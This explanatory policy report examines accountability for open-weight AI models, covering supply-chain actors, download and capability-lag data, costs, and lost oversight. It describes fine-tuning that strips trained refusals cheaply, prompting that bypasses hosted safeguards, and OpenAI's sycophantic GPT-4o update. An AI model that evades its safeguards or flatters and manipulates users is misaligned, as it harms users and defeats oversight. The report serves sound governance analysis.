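# Accountability mechanisms needed alongside open release of AI model weights

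## What open weights are and what accountability requires

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. People can then run the model on their own machines, modify it and redistribute it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Accountability mechanisms make someone answerable for what happens after release. They include audits, licence terms, platform rules, courts, regulators and informal pressures such as fear of reputational damage. People disagree about which of these still work once the weights are public, and about who should provide whatever accountability is missing.

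### Weights, further training and degrees of openness

The weights of a neural network are numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts them gradually until the network's outputs fit the training data. After that, they determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with those files and the right hardware can run the model without asking permission.

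Further training, or fine-tuning, continues that adjustment on a smaller set of new examples. A firm might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand Welsh legal letters so that it drafts such letters well. Fine-tuning can also remove behaviour. A text model that refuses to write a phishing email usually does so because training shaped its weights that way, so an adapter can weaken the refusal by training the model on examples of compliance. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets eroded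 a model's safety training. An adapter can therefore do damage unintentionally, which makes it harder to assign fault.

People often call such models open source, usually inaccurately. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, reserves the term "Open Source AI" for systems whose makers also release the training code and the training data, or a full account of the data where the law forbids sharing it. An outsider with only the weights can test what a model does but is unlikely to find out when in training it acquired a bias. Full openness is rare. In 2026 the analyst firm RedMonk sorted a sample of 68 models by categories from the G7 countries and counted 28 as closed. Of the other 40, half had licences approved by the Open Source Initiative and half had other terms, and none met the G7's definition of open source AI.

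A hosted model stays on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. Some arrangements fall in between, such as letting only vetted researchers download the weights. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can release a hosted model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release.

### The chain of actors

A published model tends to pass through several organisations before it reaches a user. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub, distinguishes model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers. Storing files and running models are quite different jobs, so splitting the hosting role in two and adding the user gives six positions.

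The *developer* trains the model and decides whether to publish its weights. An *adapter* changes a published model and may republish the result, called a *derivative*. A *hosting platform* such as Hugging Face or ModelScope offers weights for download. An *inference provider* runs published models on its own computers and sells access to them. A *deployer* uses a model in a product or for a task, and the *user* is whoever types the request. An inference provider can monitor its customers' requests, but a platform that only serves files cannot see how a model is used after it is downloaded. Partnership on AI concedes that monitoring downloaded copies may be infeasible.

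*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 large model makers, collected more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 connected actors. Many held several roles at once, and some relationships ran in loops, so the researchers prefer to call it a network rather than a chain. Because their map covers organisations and draws on news stories, press releases and company blogs, it would miss actors such as a private person who uploads an altered model under a nickname.

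Dries Buytaert writes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that open weights "unbundle control". One company trains, distributes, updates and supervises a hosted model, while a different party may do each of those jobs for an open-weight model. Buytaert, who founded the open-source web-publishing project Drupal and firmly supports open weights, acknowledges that this unbundling makes it harder to say who is responsible for a harm.

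### Accountability and its neighbours

The most workable definition of accountability comes from the study of public administration. Mark Bovens developed it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) to establish whether European Union bodies answer to anyone. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, parliament, auditor or professional tribunal, or one person, such as a journalist.

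Bovens's definition is deliberately narrow. It excludes an account that an actor gives when it likes and to nobody in particular, because there is no obligation and no forum. It also excludes an account that cannot lead to consequences, which Bovens dismisses as "non-committal provision of information". The consequences need only be possible, and he defines them broadly. They include a ruined public image, or action by a parliament in response to the findings of an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone. This breadth matters for AI because several of the candidate forums have no power to fine anybody. Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences, and anyone who thinks explanation and debate are enough will find far more accountability in the world than Bovens does.

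Bovens had officials in mind, who owe an account because the public has delegated power to them. A software company holds no such delegated power. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, therefore draw on an older moral idea to place people who contribute to a harm through faulty action among the actors, and people who suffer it, or their representatives, in the forum. Applying this to any AI system still requires specifying who answers, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

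People most often confuse accountability with transparency. The Open Source Initiative writes that weights reveal only a fraction of the information needed for "full accountability", which suggests that releasing the missing code and data would complete it. Tse and colleagues go further and say that open-weight models are subject to a kind of external accountability that closed ones are not, because outsiders can examine them. Under Bovens's definition, such information is only an input to accountability. Researchers who download a model and find it biased have learned something valuable, but nobody yet has to reply to them. Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of transparency technology, cites an example from England, which replaced formal audits of local authorities with a duty to publish datasets, mostly without context. Accountability became weaker. Residents had the data but no auditor with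 the time and training to use it. The same research found that publication can help where the official auditors are corrupt, so the effect of disclosure depends on what it replaces.

Responsibility can also exist without accountability. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a personnel officer whose managers push her to use rating software that she barely understands. The managers share responsibility for a bad decision, but an employee who loses a promotion can demand an explanation only from the personnel department. Liability is a duty to compensate, which can be met without the duty to answer that accountability involves. Under a strict liability rule, which requires payment without proof of fault, a company could pay a customer misled by its chatbot without ever explaining what went wrong. Safety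 can also improve without accountability. If a developer quietly removes dangerous chemistry from its training data, the model is safer, but no outsider can ask how well the filter worked or object when the developer drops it the following year.

### Many hands

Even a forum with real powers has to know whom to summon. The political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that no one of them seems to have made it. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, summarize the four levels at which she found the problem: no single person in a software company makes all the decisions; separate groups write separate parts; programs depend on other programs; and the hardware may be at fault instead of the code.

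A machine learning system can contain a ready-made model that is itself the work of many people. The maker designs the model for general purposes and the buyer uses it for a specific one, and harm can arise from the mismatch. If the maker never said what the model was unfit for, it may share the blame. Knowledge about risks can also fail to pass along the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes suppliers who keep what they know to themselves, suppliers who do not realise they have created a risk, and risks that appear only when two suppliers' work is combined. In the last case, each supplier could give an honest account of its own work and the forum would still lack an explanation.

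Bovens lists four ways in which forums cope with many hands inside a large organisation. They can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member for the acts of all, or each individual for his or her own part. The first three fit an open-weight chain poorly. The chain has no common legal body and nobody at the top, since the developer cannot give the adapter orders. Punishing any participant for the whole would be as unjust as Bovens thinks it usually is within an organisation. That leaves the individual approach, which he considers the fairest, and which requires a forum to find each contributor and establish what that contributor did. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often go through many rounds of change and redistribution in several jurisdictions, so a forum may have to trace contributors across borders.

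Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through reused models as a solvable technical difficulty, and they see no objection in principle to holding most or all of the actors involved accountable. Buytaert would give each actor the duties that match what it controls. He argues that his own project, Drupal, is not to blame when somebody builds a fraudulent website with its code, but is responsible for how it handles a reported security hole. This is a sensible way to allocate duties, but it leaves open who checks that each actor has performed them. Tse and colleagues also describe responsibility for harmful modifications as still unsettled.

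### The argument in four premises

The case for adding accountability mechanisms to open release runs as follows.

1. Publishing a model's weights spreads its capability to people whom the developer has not chosen.
2. Publishing the weights also removes the developer's means of overseeing what those people do.
3. Accountability requires an informed forum that can question the people responsible and attach consequences to their conduct.
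4. Other institutions must therefore supply the information, the questioning and the consequences that publication does not.

The first premise is an empirical claim, and it can be true to varying degrees. The relevant measure is marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced actors to be able to misuse the largest models, because those models need so much hardware.

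A developer that hosts its model can hold users accountable because it can check who they are, watch for misuse, demand an explanation and close an account. It loses these powers over people who use the published weights. The developer itself remains accountable, since a court or regulator can question it about its tests and its decision to publish just as well after the release as before.

The third premise relies on Bovens's definition of accountability, which includes sanctions. A critic who leaves sanctions out will require less of the institutions in the fourth premise. The step to the fourth premise is the most open to attack, because someone could accept everything before it and conclude that the weights should stay private, or that the loss of oversight is acceptable for weak models. Defenders of openness can also reply that thousands of outside examiners amount to a forum that nobody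 had to build. The "must" in the fourth premise expresses a need, and whether any institution can meet it is a separate, empirical question.

### A test case: the pension fraud

A hypothetical case helps to compare the mechanisms. A developer publishes a text model that refuses to help with fraud. A pseudonymous adapter in another country trains the model to stop refusing and uploads the modified version to a hosting platform. A small company downloads it, runs it on rented servers and sells access by monthly subscription. The company keeps billing records but does not log conversations. One of its customers poses as a pension office, using the service to write letters and telephone scripts, and several dozen pensioners send him their savings.

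With no special mechanism in place beyond ordinary criminal law, the position is roughly this:

| Actor | Can a forum identify it? | Can a forum question it? | What sanction is available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes, about its tests and its decision to publish; it knows nothing of the customer | Bad publicity; a legal penalty only if it owed a duty concerning later changes |
| Adapter | By pseudonym, unless the platform knows more | Hardly, across a border | Loss of the account; prosecution doubtful |
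| Hosting platform | Yes | Yes, about why it carried the derivative | Pressure to delete the file, though copies survive |
| Inference provider (the small company) | Yes | Yes, but no logs exist to test its answers | Loss of business; a legal penalty if it broke a duty |
| Customer | Perhaps, through the billing records | Once the police find him | Criminal punishment |

The pensioners have the best claim to a place in the forum, but they face five parties, and four of them can truthfully say that someone else is to blame. The developer did not remove the refusals, the adapter defrauded no one, the platform only stored a file, and the company never saw the letters. The customer has no such defense, but he also had the most reason to hide his identity, for instance by paying with a stolen card.

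If the same man tries the same fraud on a model that the developer hosts itself, he has to get past the model's refusals, which are still in place. If he succeeds, the developer has his account details, his payment records and, if it keeps them, his conversations. It can suspend him and change the model for everyone, and the police need to approach only one company. These are real advantages, but they don't guarantee that misuse will be prevented. Partnership on AI notes that customers can also bypass the safeguards on hosted models through prompting and, in some cases, fine-tuning.

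Compared with open release, hosting a model makes it easier for a forum to hold the user accountable but may make it harder to hold the developer accountable. If the weights are open, an expert witness can download the original model and the derivative, give both the same fraudulent requests and show the court what the adapter changed. If the model is hosted, the expert depends on what the company agrees or is compelled to hand over, and Cooper and colleagues describe suppliers who turn independent auditors away by citing trade secrets.

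The case is harder if the customer runs the derivative on his own computer instead of subscribing. There are then no billing records and no intermediary that might have noticed him, and the police have only the bank transfers to follow.

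## How far published weights spread capability

The first premise is that publishing a model's weights spreads its capability to people the developer has not chosen. "Spread" can mean that people can get the files, run them, change them, or have a say in how models are built. Almost anyone with an internet connection and enough disk space can get published weights, but to run the model they must own suitable hardware or pay somebody who does. They can also alter the model's behaviour, but they can rarely rebuild it without the training data and code. Publication gives them no say in what the developer makes next.

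### Counting downloads

Most of the evidence about who gets the files comes from Hugging Face, the largest hosting platform. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models there from November 2023 to March 2026. It counts every request for a model's files as a download, so a script that fetches the same model 50 times in a day adds 50. The report used a statistical filter to remove abnormal daily spikes up to July 2025, and unfiltered totals from August 2025.

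By March 2026, Lambert and Brand had counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. The total, 2.04 billion, was six times that of a year earlier, though elsewhere they report over 3 billion downloads of the models they track. The filter may explain the discrepancy. It may also exaggerate the growth, because it removed downloads from the earlier months but not the later ones. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama.

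In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, use the platform's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They count one download per user per day, so a script that downloads a model 50 times in a day adds one. They also drop models with fewer than 200 downloads, which leaves 851,000 models and 97.6% of all downloads. For their rankings, they count a download only if the model was less than a year old when it was downloaded, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M in its routine tests.

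Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, users with no known affiliation supplied 33.8% of downloads and international or online groups 23.8%, ahead of China with 17.1% and the United States with 15.8%. The leading uploader was lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other people's models, with 16.4%. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Qwen 4.6%.

Qwen has nearly half the downloads in one study and under 5% in the other because the studies measure different things. Lambert and Brand look only at prominent language models, while Longpre and colleagues include image, speech and video models. The Longpre ranking also credits each download to whoever uploaded the file, so a repackaged Qwen model counts for the repackager. The periods differ too, and Qwen grew fastest after August 2025. Lambert and Brand's ATOM figures are better for seeing whose work people build on, while the uploader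 ranking is better for finding whom a forum would have to contact about a particular file.

### Counting derivatives

Derivatives are some evidence that people can modify models as well as download them. Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by a label in which the uploader names the parent model. They exclude any with five or fewer downloads, as well as copies merely converted to run on a personal computer. By this measure, Chinese models were the parents of 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. Nearly all of these came from Qwen, whose share of new derivatives was 69%. Llama's share had fallen to 11% from a peak of 44% in August 2024.

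These shares are based on what people who adapt models declare. They leave out anyone who omits the label, perhaps because the derivative has lost its safeguards, and anyone who alters a model but never uploads it. The excluded conversions also matter, because many people use them to get a model small enough for a laptop. Longpre and colleagues treat the groups that make these conversions as a new layer of intermediaries between developers and users.

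### Why downloads are a poor guide to use

A company can download a model once and serve ten thousand customers from the saved file. Inference providers and cloud companies do this routinely, and Lambert and Brand acknowledge that their method undercounts them. Their counts also leave out ModelScope and other platforms. Bots and automated tests inflate the counts, especially for small models, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads counted. Removing repeat requests corrects some of this inflation but not the undercounting.

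Lambert and Brand reply that the other measures of use correlate strongly with downloads. This seems right for countries. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many inference providers, Chinese models handled 72.7% of the open-model traffic counted in January 2026. But developers rank differently on the two measures. DeepSeek led that traffic with 31.1%, followed by the phone maker Xiaomi with 27.2%, although Qwen had far more downloads than either. However, OpenRouter supplied figures for only the ten busiest open models each month, and Longpre and colleagues rejected it as a source because its customers and its choice of models are unrepresentative.

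DeepSeek's R1 was the most downloaded of the models created in the year to August 2025. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, in contrast to newer models such as Kimi K3. That is surely an exaggeration, but it would be hard to refute from download counts, and nobody can observe most private copies unless an owner leaves a server exposed to the internet.

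### How far behind the best hosted models

Download counts also don't measure how capable the downloaded model is. Researchers usually express that capability as a lag, the time since a hosted model first performed as well as the best open-weight model.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in computer attack skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases this estimate on two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a data analyst and the hardest to a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released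 four months earlier. In the second, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI relies less on the network result because it has few such networks, and they contain no defenders. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Later evidence supports the estimate. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI found that a model whose weights were released in November 2026 performed about as well as a hosted model from June.

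The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines results from many tests with item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. Every 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 91%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and Opus 4.6 on cyber skills, a lag of four months. In the spring, CAISI had placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

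The choice of tests can matter more than the statistics. On one public set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and the leading American models scored between 97% and 100%. Scores this close to the maximum can't reveal a gap, and a developer may have trained on a public test without meaning to. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, while the American models scored between 60.7% and 80.1%. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's own test it scored well below Opus 4.6.

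The best open-weight models trailed hosted models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Its later estimate for cyber capabilities suggests a longer lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored about the same as hosted models from six to seven months earlier, between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April). They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

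Much of the difference from AISI's figure comes from the choice of end date. Epoch AI counted back from October, but Z.ai had unveiled GLM-5.3 in August (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026). Counting from one release to the other, as AISI does, gives roughly four to five months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the lag both ways for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The lag was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November and had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared.

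| Estimate | Open-weight model | Hosted model it roughly matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months at release |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months at release |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months at release |
| Mantell and Stewart, cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (March and April 2026) | 6 to 7 months, counted in October |
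| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka, general index | Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days at release |

All of these compare an open model with hosted models that the tester knew about. Raschka points out that laboratories may reach the same scores earlier with models they keep private, which would make the real lag longer.

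The lag between hosted and open-weight models determines how much notice institutions have. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software attacks unaided, only to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could do this too. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and GLM-5.3 still scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index. Even so, a regulator or hosting platform that watches the best hosted models has perhaps half a year to prepare for an open-weight model of similar ability.

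### What it costs to run a large model

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold the weights in fast memory. The gigabytes needed are roughly the number of parameters in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. eWeek reports that GLM-5.2 has a base of 700 billion parameters. CAISI ran the model at eight bits per parameter, which it believes is also the version Z.ai serves to customers. At that precision, the weights need about 700 gigabytes, or proportionally less if the true parameter count is smaller.

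Running the model on one's own hardware realistically requires a full server of eight chips. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so five are just too few, and such chips usually come in servers of eight. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,300 for a 30-day month, whether or not anyone uses it. Buying one would cost several hundred thousand dollars. The largest models need more memory. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a total of 2.8 trillion parameters. At eight bits per parameter, the weights alone would fill twenty H200s.

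*Through an inference provider.* AISI estimated that one attempt on its simulated network, with a limit of 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), costs $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's advertised prices, though other providers may charge more or less. The same run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which made less progress. At GLM-5.2's 46 cents per million tokens, the monthly rent of the server would buy about 38 billion tokens. Only a very busy operator, or one with a strong reason for privacy, would have reason to rent the server instead. The fraudster in the pension case would use far fewer tokens. Ten thousand letters of a thousand tokens each would cost him under $50 even at ten times AISI's average price.

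Compression, or quantization, stores each parameter in fewer bits, usually with some loss of quality. At four bits, GLM-5.2 still needs 350 gigabytes, far too much for a laptop, so people who want to run a model on one generally choose a smaller model. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 gigabytes at four bits and costs nothing to run apart from the electricity, but it is much weaker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. If that still holds, the capability of today's largest models should reach ordinary computers within about a year of reaching data centres.

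### Hardware, skill and the few suppliers

Tse and colleagues' expectation that mainly well-resourced actors could misuse the largest models is therefore right about people who run their own copies, but much less convincing about people who pay by the token. Most people who lack the hardware will use an inference provider, which can at least see their requests and payments. Someone who needs to avoid detection has to find a careless provider, pay for a server or settle for a weaker model.

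Skill may be a more durable barrier than cost. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. That price would stop few criminals, but the researchers knew what to ask for and how to check the result. The experiment does not show how well a novice would have done. Intermediaries lower the skill required, since a person who downloads a ready-made derivative does not need to know how to train or compress a model.

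Qwen's 69% share of derivatives is a reason to doubt that capability has spread very far, because it leaves many developers heavily dependent on Alibaba, which could stop publishing at any time. They are still less dependent than customers of a hosted model, because Alibaba cannot take back the versions people already have. The lead in popularity has also passed from France's Mistral to Meta to Alibaba within about three years. Longpre and colleagues, who cover every kind of model, found that developers outside the top 20 had raised their share of downloads from about 20% to over half, even when a derivative's downloads were credited to the maker of its parent model.

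Having few suppliers partly helps accountability, because a forum that wants to know how most language-model derivatives got their basic abilities has only a handful of developers to question. But many of them are in China, so a European or American regulator would have to question developers abroad.

### Access without control

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that releasing even a very open model does not change who controls how models are built. Outsiders can inspect, reuse and extend the model, but a few large companies still have the computing power, data and paid labour needed to build the next one. Those companies also gain when outsiders improve the tools their products run on. The trend in disclosure supports this concern. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads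 in 2022 to 39% in 2025, so a growing share of downloaded models come without data that would help people understand or reproduce them.

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things people may mean by the term: wider use of AI, wider participation in its development, wider sharing of its profits, and wider influence over decisions about it. These goals can conflict. A company that decides alone to publish a model's weights widens use and development but gives the public no say in the decision, and the public might have voted to keep the weights private if the model was dangerous.

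Defenders of open weights can answer that a user who holds the files has more control than a customer does, though less than the developer does. The user controls only their own copy, but they can keep a version the developer has abandoned or train away a behaviour the developer chose. For example, a hospital that has tested one version thoroughly can keep using it.

The argument about control barely weakens the first premise. A fraudster can use Alibaba's or Z.ai's models without having any influence over the companies' plans. If anything, the argument strengthens the case for further institutions, because it adds a requirement that publication does not meet, namely that the developer answer for what it builds to the people who will live with it.

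Hosted models also spread capability, and a free chatbot may reach more people than published weights that need an eight-chip server to run. Publishing weights extends capability to people the developer would have turned away and to people unwilling to use its service on its terms. None of these counts measures how many such people there are or how many intend harm.

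## What publication removes from oversight and what it adds

The second premise is that publishing a model's weights removes the developer's means of overseeing how people use it. This is almost entirely true of copies that people run themselves, but less true of copies run by an inference provider, which can take over some of the oversight. Publication also gives outsiders ways to examine the model that they rarely have when the weights are unpublished.

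### What becomes of each means of oversight

According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a developer that hosts a model can monitor use, limit the number of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It can do this because every request passes through computers it controls, whereas a downloaded copy need not send anything back to the developer.

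| Means of oversight | Hosted model | Downloaded copy | Who can still use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The developer can verify customers | Mostly lost; the developer can ask for a name before the first download | Inference providers, for their own customers |
| Usage logs | The developer can record requests and answers | Lost | Whoever runs the copy, if they choose to keep logs |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them and users cannot switch them off | The developer can supply them, but whoever runs the copy can switch them off | Inference providers and deployers |
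| Account bans | The developer can cut a user off | Lost, because there is no account | Inference providers, though a banned customer can go elsewhere |
| Updates | The developer changes the model for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, which holders may ignore | Each holder, for their own copy |
| Withdrawal | The developer can shut the model down | The developer can delete its own files, but other copies still work | Hosting platforms, for the files they carry |
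| Refusals trained into the model | Kept, though users sometimes get round them | Kept at first, but further training can remove them | Adapters, who can strengthen or weaken them |

Tse and colleagues would add labelling. A host can mark text or images as AI-made, but anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave the mark out.

Filters are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* acknowledges that users can easily disable filters published alongside a model, but still recommends them because they prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated users. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns businesses that they may need extra safeguards to match those in OpenAI's own products. A hospital would probably add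 these safeguards, but the company that served the pension fraudster had no reason to.

Controls on hosted models have their own failures. In 2024, Hugging Face told a US government consultation that content blocks are easy to bypass and can stop researchers who are acting in good faith. Hugging Face had the second problem itself two years later, when it turned to an open-weight model to defend itself after a commercial one refused, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

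### The power to reverse a release

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses, though OpenAI's tests before launch had mostly looked good. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and the fault was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything to get the previous version back.

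OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. Casper and colleagues, who draw the comparison, put its Hugging Face downloads at over 3 million a month. If the model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask platforms to remove the old one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though determined ones can find a copy elsewhere.

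Each holder would then decide whether to switch, and some might prefer the faulty version. The few users who tried the GPT-4o update before launch seemed to like it.

Because a release is irreversible, the developer has to find dangerous faults beforehand. OpenAI therefore trained versions of gpt-oss-120b for harmful use and concluded that they stayed below its threshold for high biological or cyber risk. That was a sensible precaution, but the GPT-4o episode shows how much a developer's pre-release tests can miss.

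A company that can withdraw a model may still choose not to. Hugging Face points out that withdrawal may cost too much once a model is built into a popular product.

### How long built-in safeguards last

A model's published weights include its trained refusals, but a modest amount of further training can undo them. This is possible because a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text, and developers usually add refusals afterwards. That later training tends to leave the knowledge in place and change whether the model uses it.

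*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies consistently undid existing defences within several hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning dangerous knowledge during pretraining. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents related to dangerous biology filtered out. Their stricter filter looked only for listed terms and removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then attacked the models with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

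The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Further training on harmless text quickly defeated those other defences but did not restore the knowledge that filtering had removed. Filtering could therefore help prevent people from accidentally weakening a safeguard when they adapt a model.

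The protection has several limits:

- *Supplied information.* A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it. Another defence helped with this, but none of the combinations withstood every attack.
- *Behaviour that needs no special knowledge.* Filtering seems to work for precise scientific facts and not for tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to comply. It would be little use against the pension fraud, since any model that can write a polite letter has the necessary knowledge.
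- *The test itself.* The models were small, and multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology stood in for real dangers.
- *The cost of an attack.* The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which comes to roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the real obstacle. The stand-in dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make.

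Later evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering did not work for gpt-oss. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much further training to acquire that knowledge as a model protected by filtering alone. But *Deep Ignorance* may overstate how much of the resistance comes from missing knowledge, according to *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) still calls robust protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem.

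Even a filter that nobody could undo would only limit what a model can do. The developer would still not know who was using the model or for what.

### What outsiders can examine

Anyone can test published weights without asking the developer or revealing what they are looking for. The US testing body CAISI found the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. CAISI did not need the developer's permission, although it might have found the same thing by testing a hosted version.

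*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for this kind of scrutiny, drawing on a meeting of over 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. It argues that openness can make AI safer because outsiders can examine models independently, many parties can fix problems for themselves, and more cultures can have a say in oversight. Mozilla helped to fund the meeting, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that publish models, such as Meta and Mistral. The paper relies more on arguments and examples than on measurements. Its idea of openness includes shared tools and public governance, so publishing weights provides only part of what it recommends.

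Some standard measures of accuracy require a model's probability scores, which certain hosted services do not disclose. A finding that matters in court also depends on these scores. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much 14 models had memorised from 200 books. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50.

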